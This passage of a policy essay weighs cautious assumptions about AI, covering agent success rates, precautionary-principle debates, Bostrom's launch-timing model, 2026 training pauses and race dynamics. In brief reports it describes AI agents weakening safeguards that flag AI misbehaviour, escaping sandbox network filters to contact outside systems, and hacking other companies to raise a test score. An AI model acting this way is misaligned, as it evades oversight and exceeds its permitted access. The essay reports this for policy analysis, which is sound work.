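The burden of the restriction also fell unevenly. Anthropic gave up sales. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limited to a few major technology companies. These companies could repair their own products, which benefited everyone who used them. But a hospital with old custom software got neither the model nor the repairs, and still faced attackers using cheap open models. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have helped the attackers too. A better remedy would be to admit more defenders and pay for people to repair flaws as well as for computers to find them.

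### When the safe guess is low

Glasswing relied on Mythos to find flaws, so the conservative assumption for that purpose was that it would miss many of them. The browser maker Mozilla considered the model as capable as an elite security researcher, but said it had not revealed any new kinds of flaw.

A planner can consistently assume that the same model is strong for attackers but weak for defenders if attack and defence use different skills. Epoch AI's review suggests that they partly do, because Mythos improved more clearly at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, which still takes people time. Where the skills overlap, a planner should check two cases, one in which the model is strong for both sides and one in which it is weak for both, since either could turn out worse.

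A single published figure can need both treatments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's AI agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

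A reader of these figures who worries that AI will soon speed up its own development faster than anyone can make it safe should lean toward overestimating the agents' abilities, but one who plans to have the agents do safety research should lean toward underestimating them.

| What the figure leaves open | Cautious reading if the worry is runaway progress | Cautious reading if a safety plan relies on the agents |
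|---|---|---|
| Why did the rate double? | The agents became more capable | Researchers learned which tasks to hand over |
| What about the other 54 percent? | Many needed only a little human help | They all failed |
| Can agents try again? | Yes, and one success is enough | Only if someone can tell which attempt worked |
| Will other tasks go as well? | Yes | No, because safety research is harder to specify |

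OpenAI's data don't settle these questions. The company warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the doubling does not measure ability alone.

The two readings lead to very different numbers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had daily peaks averaging at least four agents running at once. If four agents, each with a 46 percent chance of success, attempt the same task independently and a test shows which of them succeeded, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.54⁴, or about 91 percent. Someone worried about runaway progress should plan for a figure like that, because much work on capabilities has a clear score to aim for. But if a safety project has five steps, each depending on the one before, and nobody is available to correct mistakes, the chance that an agent completes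 all five is 0.46⁵, or about 2 percent.

Neither 91 nor 2 percent is a forecast. Agents often fail at a task for the same reason, in which case four attempts are little better than one, and a real safety project would have people checking the work. Even so, if the agents return 100 results, of which 46 are sound, and reviewers catch four-fifths of the faulty ones, about 11 faulty results get through and make up almost one in five of the results the reviewers accept.

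Success rates also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A safety plan should use the rate for the work it needs, or a rate nearer the bottom of the range if nobody has measured that work. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI also criticised the agents' research judgement, which matters more for open-ended alignment questions than for tasks with known answers.

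A company can easily make the unsafe error in both judgments. It might cite the 54 percent as proof that its agents are too weak to speed up research dangerously, and the 46 percent as proof that they can take over much of the safety work. To rely on the second claim, it also needs evidence about what the agents do when nobody is watching. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, and an agent has to be fairly capable to do that.

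## Is delay the cautious choice when waiting also does harm?

A developer that lacks such evidence can wait until it has some. Waiting is cautious if the only danger is that a new system might do harm. But people may also die because they lack something the system could have provided, and a developer that ignores those deaths will wait too long.

### Weak and strong precaution

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, which few people object to, a lack of proof is no reason to delay protection. Governments adopted a version of it, limited to cost-effective measures, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment.

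The strong form of the precautionary principle requires precautions whenever an activity might cause harm, and anyone who wants to go ahead must prove that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners wrote in 1998, comes close to this.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it forbids approving a new drug because the drug might have fatal side effects, but it also forbids withholding the drug because patients might die without it. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice new and vivid dangers and treat the present situation as harmless.

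Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the principle to cases where the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the precaution guarantees, and face a realistic possibility of an outcome they can't accept if they choose another option. He took most of these conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. The developer who withheld a model at a loss of 49, to avoid a possible loss of 50, fails the second condition because it had a great deal to gain by releasing a harmless model.

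Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), argues that the precautionary principle must be applied consistently, so that the version used to recommend a precaution doesn't also condemn it, and proportionately, so that people choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid burning coal, it is also enough to forbid a carbon tax, which could conceivably wreck the economy. Steel would require stronger evidence of danger, until the principle forbade burning coal but allowed the tax.

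Both replies answer Sunstein by requiring people to consider the harm from going ahead and the harm from waiting. People therefore need some idea of how much harm waiting does, which researchers have tried to estimate for nuclear power and self-driving cars.

### Japan's reactors

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned more imported fuel, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates how many people died because of the higher prices. Prices rose by as much as 38 percent, and rose most where power companies had relied most on nuclear energy, so the researchers could compare regions. They found that people used less electricity where it cost more, and that very cold weather killed more people there as a result.

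"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" estimates that higher electricity prices after Japan shut down its nuclear plants caused about 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014. That is slightly more than the 1,232 deaths that a newspaper attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima. The estimate covers 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If the death rate was the same in the rest of the country, the total would be about 4,600. The estimate also leaves out deaths from air pollution caused by burning fossil fuels in place of nuclear power.

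People used less electricity because of government energy-saving campaigns as well as higher prices. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Incentives other than price explained most of the fall in consumption. That makes it harder to say how many deaths the higher prices caused, but it supports the broader claim that saving electricity killed people.

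The comparison with the evacuation is weaker than it looks, because closing the other reactors after Fukushima could only prevent another accident. If there was a 5 percent chance of a second accident that would kill 1,232 people, the closures saved about 62 lives in expectation but caused at least 1,280 deaths. They could be justified only if the next accident might have been far worse, for example by forcing a much larger city to evacuate. A few months of inspections would also have done much less harm than years without the reactors.

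### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled what would happen if regulators allowed self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average American driver, or waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They varied how fast people would adopt the cars, how fast the cars would improve and how safe ordinary cars would become. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that across 500 scenarios, introducing the cars early always saved more lives in the long run, and usually in the short run too.

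In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer.

Nearly all of those lives depend on the assumption that early sales let the cars improve and spread sooner. Very few depend on the cars being 10 percent safer at the start. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so if such cars had driven one mile in every hundred that year, they would have saved about 37 lives. Kalra's husband had co-founded a company that develops self-driving vehicles, though RAND says this didn't influence the work.

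Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, but driverless taxis have since partly tested the assumption. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers in four cities. Per mile, the taxis had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind reported to police, and 81 percent fewer that caused injuries. They had driven only about 50 million miles, or 0.02 percent of what people drove in the same places. Waymo's own analysis now covers more than 270 million miles and shows 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, which works out at about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

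The taxis came close to RAND's 75 percent standard, and on some measures passed it, without mass sales, so a strict standard for selling self-driving cars to everyone need not have delayed them until 2040. But Waymo succeeded by starting with a few cars in a few cities and learning from driving on public roads. A rule that kept every imperfect car off those roads might have caused the delay that Kalra and Groves feared.

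These figures have limits. During the IIHS study, Waymo's taxis did not use freeways, where human drivers have 22 percent of their police-reported crashes, and the taxis often had nobody inside to be hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out. Waymo's crash rate was only 35 percent lower than human drivers' in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can work out their crash rates. The data also can't show whether the taxis prevent deaths, because at the US average of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo covered.

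Kalra had warned that a backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry. In 2023 a taxi run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later abandoned the service, but Waymo kept expanding. For cars, at least, the backlash against one careless company did not stop the whole industry.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

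A bad self-driving car might at worst cause a series of crashes before a regulator withdraws it, but superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that even this danger doesn't justify a very long wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation.

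Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching now is better than never launching when

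(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative because technology might extend life by much more than he assumes. Using a low figure does weaken the case for launching. But he also assumes that everybody would get the new treatments as soon as the launch succeeded, which strengthens the case.

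He then lets people choose when to launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the probability that a launch today would fail, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that probability. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay at all if the result is negative. The table shows the answers in years.

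| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 28.2 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate or slow rate. A short wait is enough if research reduces the risk very quickly, and waiting usually achieves little if research barely reduces it.

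Under the model, launching can be the right choice even when the risk is high. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch once it is down to about 19 percent, however high it started. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2 percent of the people who would have survived the launch would die during that year.

In Bostrom's model, caring less about the distant future lengthens the delay, and so does an aversion to gambling with one's life. A better quality of life after launch shortens it. The most important complication he considers is that safety research may go much faster once researchers have the finished system to study. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then a long slowdown. The best plan is then usually to develop the system quickly and pause for months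 to a few years before using it widely. In many of his scenarios, people should even speed up development.

He also considers tests that give some evidence of how dangerous the system is. Suppose its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, so the average is 50 percent, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. If it passes one test, the average falls to about 20 percent. People with such tests should decide what results would justify launching and keep working until they get them, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

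One of Bostrom's simplifications makes delay look more harmful than it is. He assumes that people die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year, or about 200 million deaths annually. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, less than 0.8 percent of the population. The real rate is lower because most deaths come late in life and half the world is still young. With that rate, and allowing for the present population to age, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year is about ten years instead of eight months.

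The delays also depend on superintelligence being the only way to get the cures. Bostrom acknowledges that a separate breakthrough against ageing would justify waiting longer. If ordinary medicine and weaker AI reduced the death rate to a tenth of what he assumes, the best delay for a 50 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year would rise from 9 years to 32.

### Whose interests count?

The best launch date varies even among people now alive. For the same 50 percent risk, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone who expects to live 10 more years, and nearly 13 years for someone who expects to live 60 more. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

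Counting future generations changes the answer much more. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that if all possible future people count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Even if future generations together count for only ten times as much as everyone alive today, in the case where waiting ended at a risk of 19 percent in the model, it would now continue until the risk was about 2 percent.

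When Bostrom introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he wrote that he had planned to analyse the question from this perspective too, but left that analysis out because the paper was already long. He warned that other factors would matter in choosing the best date overall. Critics replied that people would quote the 97 percent figure anyway. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and doubts he will reach 65 if the race to superintelligence continues, called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

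Some critics also pointed out that a count of life-years leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a heart patient can refuse the operation, while a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for everybody, including young and healthy people who would have preferred to wait.

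Gardiner's second condition helps explain how people can disagree about delay without either side misjudging the odds. A dying patient has a great deal to gain from a successful launch, so she has no reason to care only about the worst case. A healthy parent who is content with an ordinary lifespan for herself and her children may care little about living to 1,400, so the principle applies to her.

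Delay does permanent harm to the people who die during it. But a society that has waited too long can launch the next day and help everyone who is left. Waiting preserves the option to launch later, which a failed launch would destroy.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is an example of a short, reversible delay. On September 20, an AI agent got past the network filters of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and contacted a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT kept working during the pause.

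OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company abandoned the training run involved, planned a new one with more work on alignment, and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. On September 28 it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company still had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

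If the pause delayed every future medical benefit by the full 11 days, it could lead to up to 1.9 million deaths. Even if we count only people alive today, the pause would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 4,400. The real delay was probably shorter, since research other than training and testing could continue. But outsiders can't measure how much the pause reduced the risk. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also paused some training in the summer, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. That pause didn't prevent the September escape, though OpenAI considered it less serious than the first escape.

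In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a more powerful model before they use it to help build the next one. He argues that the chance of AI causing a disaster isn't fixed, because developers can change it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

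These waits apply to each new generation of models, so they would delay superintelligence by more than the length of a single wait, but the total delay would still be fairly short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain a year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months for each new model.

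In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14 days. He compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

A fixed wait is easier to enforce than OpenAI's condition, since anyone can count the days, whereas a company judges its own confidence. But in Bostrom's model of testing, a delay helps most if bad results can extend it. Amodei's proposal partly allows for this, because it would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training. The 60 days would then be the minimum time for testing. If they were the maximum, a company could wait them out and go ahead with a model that had failed.

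### Stopping for longer

Some people think months are far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the race. He and Bostrom disagree partly about the numbers in the table. Even by Bostrom's calculations, someone who starts with a 95 percent risk and expects it to fall by 10 percent a year should wait more than 15 years.

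An 11-day pause easily passes Steel's consistency test because nobody has described a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. A worldwide halt with no end date is a harder case. Bostrom warns that enforcing one might require a dangerously powerful state, that countries might go to war over accusations of cheating, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. People might decide on each proposed launch date to wait a little longer. Lifland's plan reduces this last danger because it includes conditions for ending the pause.

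Another objection is that a pause only stores up progress. If companies stop training large models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they may leap ahead when they resume, and people will have had no chance to adapt to the models in between. A longer pause allows a larger leap. Suppose that each year these improvements double what a company can do with the same budget. After 60 days, it can do 12 percent more, but after two years it can do four times as much. A long pause would therefore need a limit on how fast companies could catch up afterwards, while a 60-day pause would hardly need one.

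A pause may also give the lead to someone less careful. Suppose a leading company's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pause would reduce this to 8 percent. A rival's system has a 15 percent chance. If *q* is the probability that the pause lets the rival launch first, the risk after pausing is 8 + 7*q* percent, so pausing lowers the risk only if *q* is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. A company three months ahead could probably pause for 60 days and keep its lead. A company one month ahead probably couldn't, unless its rivals paused too.

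Amodei's proposal deals with part of this problem by applying the same wait to every American developer. It would not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China. A large lead is a better argument for a short pause than against one, since the leader can use some of that time to work on safety and still be ahead.

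## What should governments assume about when powerful AI will arrive?

A government that expects transformative AI in 2028 has reason to start testing models, guarding laboratories and preparing for mass unemployment now. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, the government will have paid for these measures early and may have burdened its industry for decades. A common argument is that preparing too early does far less harm than preparing too late, so governments should plan for early arrival. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examined this argument for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and accepted it only in part.

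The case for assuming early arrival is that preparing too late is likely to do more harm than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous models without safeguards, regulators may improvise badly, and better-organised countries may pull ahead. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will still have its testing laboratories, trained staff and monitoring systems, which are useful anyway.

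The case against assuming that powerful AI will arrive soon is that preparing too early does real harm that is hard to see. Complicated rules favour big companies that can afford lawyers. They can also discourage people from publishing open models or using today's AI for defence, and nobody can count the research that never started. Suppose a testing rule costs 500 small companies $200,000 each. The total is $100 million, but no single loss will make the national news, and the total excludes companies that were never founded because of the rule.

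Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument can justify almost any spending. If officials value avoiding a global catastrophe at $100 trillion, a programme that reduces its probability by one in a million is worth $100 million, but nobody can tell such a programme from one that does nothing. Officials can still ask how the programme would prevent the catastrophe and whether something else would do more for the same money.

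RAND recommends looking first for measures that work reasonably well whenever powerful AI arrives, such as hiring technical experts, learning to test models, tracking their capabilities and setting up international forums. Defence planners already work this way. They prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

For other measures, the right assumption depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues at RAND say security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous ability that catches a government unprepared does much more harm than a testing laboratory built too soon. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but the government has to build the system for delivering it years earlier, since new unemployment insurance needs legislation, money and staff. They therefore reject early arrival as a general assumption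 but adopt it as a conservative one for security.

### Signs that the plan is out of date

A government that starts with flexible measures has to know when to change them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that plans based on powerful AI arriving late need revising if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The share of research that AI has automated is hard to measure. Suppose AI does 80 of a laboratory's 100 tasks, each of which would take a researcher an hour, and people do the other 20, which take ten hours each. AI has then automated 80 percent of the tasks but only 29 percent of the work, measured in researcher hours.

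Partly for such reasons, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating these signs as automatic triggers for a response. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People struggle to define a threshold in advance, and they argue about what it means once AI reaches it. That is a good reason not to fix the response beforehand. But a government that commits to nothing can explain away every sign, so governments could at least promise a public review within a month of each one.

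The greater difficulty is time, since Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready under the shortest timelines. When they wrote in early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly put the arrival of powerful AI in the 2030s. Several prominent forecasts have since moved to much earlier dates. A government that takes those forecasts seriously should begin with whatever it can finish in months. For example, it can give existing testers access to unreleased models long before it can train new testers.

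### Regretting too much and regretting too little

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on policy, sorted policies in a similar way in March 2025, in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He listed "no regret" actions that would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. These included independent testing of models, better monitoring of the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and more spending on security at leading AI companies.

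He set these against actions that people would probably regret if AI came late. One was security so strict that it would make life extremely unpleasant for a laboratory's staff and slow their work. Companies might abandon such security after a few years. Another was a law requiring outside testing of every model before release, which was voluntary at the time. He feared a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed the year before.

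Clark thought powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, and perhaps by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He wrote that if it did, the no-regret actions would "almost certainly not" be enough.

Critics thought Clark was understating the danger. They found it strange for a leader of Anthropic to worry about slower technological progress when his chief executive had put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Others replied that Clark was arguing for taking the more burdensome measures more seriously. That is a fair reading of his essay, but he did not recommend any of those measures.

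His labels also bias the decision towards inaction, because they reflect only the regret from a false alarm. Suppose mandatory testing wastes 1 unit if powerful AI comes late and prevents a loss of 20 if it comes soon. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 1/21, or about 5 percent, and Clark's own estimate was far higher. His hesitation makes sense only if the law would do much more harm or much less good than this. If a backlash raised the harm from a false alarm to 10, and testing prevented a loss of only 5, the threshold would be 10/15, or about 67 percent.

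A measure is no-regret only if it helps, or at least does no harm, whether powerful AI arrives early or late. Some items on the no-regret list could fail this test. New chip factories and power stations are useful if AI arrives late, but they also help companies build stronger models sooner, so someone who thinks early arrival would be dangerous may wish the government had built fewer of them. RAND's advice to keep supporting American AI research and infrastructure whatever the timeline has the same problem.

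Burdensome measures have become more acceptable since Clark wrote, as OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access and Amodei's proposed law on testing and waiting periods show. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree immediately on a way to pace development and keep to it until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities.

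### If AI changes society slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because people had to find uses for them, make those uses reliable and reorganise their work. On this view, a sudden jump in what models can do in a laboratory need not cause sudden change in the wider world.

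Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which is society's ability to absorb and recover from any kind of harm. Governments could require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts and help the people who defend software use AI. Much of this would fit on Clark's no-regret list. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against drastic steps premised on imminent superintelligence, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, such a policy would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems that might all fail together.

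A drastic step also does more harm the longer transformative AI takes to arrive. Suppose restricting AI to three licensed companies causes the public a loss of 2 units a year through higher prices and lost research. The total loss is 6 units if transformative AI arrives in three years and 60 if it takes thirty. A law that expires after three years unless legislators renew it would limit the loss if AI arrives later than feared, provided they don't renew it out of habit.

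Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model's new ability may not help attackers much if they still face practical obstacles. The attacks reported in Britain this autumn fit this view, since ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them.

But some dangers don't depend on how fast society adopts AI. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies this summer did so before the public could adopt them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Similarly, AI could speed up AI research if a single company used it well, even while hospitals and banks were still deciding whether to buy it.

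Resilience helps in these cases too, because well-defended companies are harder to hack. It helps less against systems that improve faster than people can strengthen their defences. Slow adoption is a reasonable assumption for policy on jobs, where employers have to change how they work, but a poor one for policy on what happens inside AI laboratories.

### Planning for the worst Soviet case

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can change the date itself, because people decide how fast to build AI and they respond to forecasts. The analysis so far has left this out, treating the date like the strength of an earthquake, which doesn't change when an engineer assumes a higher figure. The United States faced this problem when it tried to estimate how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union would build.

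American intelligence officers often leaned towards the worst plausible case when estimating Soviet forces. The Cold War historian Raymond Garthoff explains in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that they considered this prudent because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending more on defence than necessary. In December 1957, shortly after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, they estimated that it might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four by then.

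Garthoff's main criticism is that the officers treated the threat as fixed. They rarely considered that their estimates would influence American policy and that the Soviet Union would react to that policy. Extra precautions against the Soviet threat could therefore increase it.

In a September 1967 speech, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara defended worst-case planning. He said the United States had to be conservative in estimating both an enemy's capabilities and its intentions, and that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" (McNamara, 1967). In his view, the country needed enough weapons to destroy an attacker's society even after a surprise attack. US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he said 400 would be enough to kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A first strike would therefore have had to eliminate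 more than four-fifths of the weapons on alert to leave fewer than 400.

He later conceded that the United States had built too much. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, he explained how he chose to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the Strategic Air Command had asked for 10,000. The missiles would take about seven years to design and deploy, so he had to judge what the Soviet Union might have by then. He didn't know its intentions, so he planned for what it was capable of building. The Soviet Union built less than that, which left the United States with more missiles than it needed to deter an attack. He believed this excess eventually stimulated "a massive nuclear build-up" by the Soviet Union.

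In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the idea that Americans always exaggerated Soviet forces. He checked 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971. Each gave a low and a high figure. The midpoint was too high only twice, and even the high figure exceeded the true number only nine times. For intercontinental missiles, the midpoint averaged two-thirds of what the Soviet Union deployed.

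Wohlstetter also denied that exaggerating a threat must lead to an arms race. A government that expects an overwhelming threat may decide that responding is futile, which was McNamara's main argument against building a large missile defence. And American spending on strategic weapons had fallen since 1961.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the worst errors Garthoff describes came before 1962 and the predictions Wohlstetter examined came after. The Soviet Union stopped at about 209 intercontinental missile launchers between 1963 and 1965, then built far more than American officials expected. Some of that growth may have been a reaction to American forces, as McNamara believed, though the timing alone can't prove it.

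An invented example shows how exaggeration could have this effect. Suppose two countries each want 40 missiles, plus one for every two they think the other has. If both count correctly, they settle at 80 each, because 40 + 80/2 = 80. If both instead overestimate the other by half, each at first thinks the other has 120 missiles and builds more. They eventually settle at 160 each, because each thinks the other has 240 and 40 + 240/2 = 160. An official looking back would conclude that the original estimate of 120 was too low, because the other country now has 160.

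The build-up stops at 160, which fits Wohlstetter's point that governments don't keep adding missiles forever. If each side estimated the other's missiles at twice the true number, each would want 40 more than the other and the build-up would never stop. In practice, they would run out of money or find a better use for it.

### When short timelines justify a race

AI forecasts can influence events in the same way. Sarma and colleagues note that predictions of early arrival attract money and talented people, which may bring the date forward, while predictions of late arrival may reduce investment or make governments complacent. They compare this to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chipmakers planned to keep pace with it because they expected their rivals to do so, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

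A prediction that powerful AI will arrive early can also lead governments to slow its development, which may make the prediction wrong. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether governments fear the technology more than they fear each other.

Some people use short timelines to argue for going faster. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that the United States had to stay well ahead of China, partly to have time to make the technology safe. If Chinese officials read such arguments and assume the worst about American plans, they also have a reason to hurry, and doing so would confirm the American fear.

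The invented losses below show how this can leave both countries worse off. They include the risk of a catastrophe and the harm to a country from falling behind.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 5 | 30 |
| Race | 12 | 20 |

A government that plans for the worst will assume that its rival is racing, and will race too, because it would then lose 20 by racing and 30 by slowing down. If both governments do this, each loses 20, when each would have lost only 5 if both had slowed down. Slowing down has the lower expected loss if the chance that the rival will also slow down is above 10/17, or about 59 percent. So in this case, good information about the rival could be enough to stop the race.

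Axios describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape. If the loss from racing against a slow rival were only 3 instead of 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and reassurance wouldn't help without some way to enforce an agreement. Which description fits the United States and China depends largely on how dangerous each thinks racing would be for the winner.

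A policy that protects a country's lead in AI in the short term may weaken that lead later, even when the government is right to want one. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. If transformative AI arrives soon, China will have less computing power when it does. But as Ord noted, the restrictions may also have strengthened China's own chip industry. That could leave the United States in a worse position if transformative AI arrives in 2035 or later.

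Suppose the restrictions leave China with 40 percent less computing power if AI comes early but 20 percent more if it comes late, and each percentage point matters equally. The restrictions then help the United States only if the chance of early arrival is above one in three. China was subsidising its own chipmakers before the restrictions began, so the late gain may be smaller than 20 percent. But an official who assumes, as a precaution, that AI will come early will overlook that gain. Late arrival is therefore the conservative assumption when checking whether the policy could backfire.

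### Building a brake before deciding to use it

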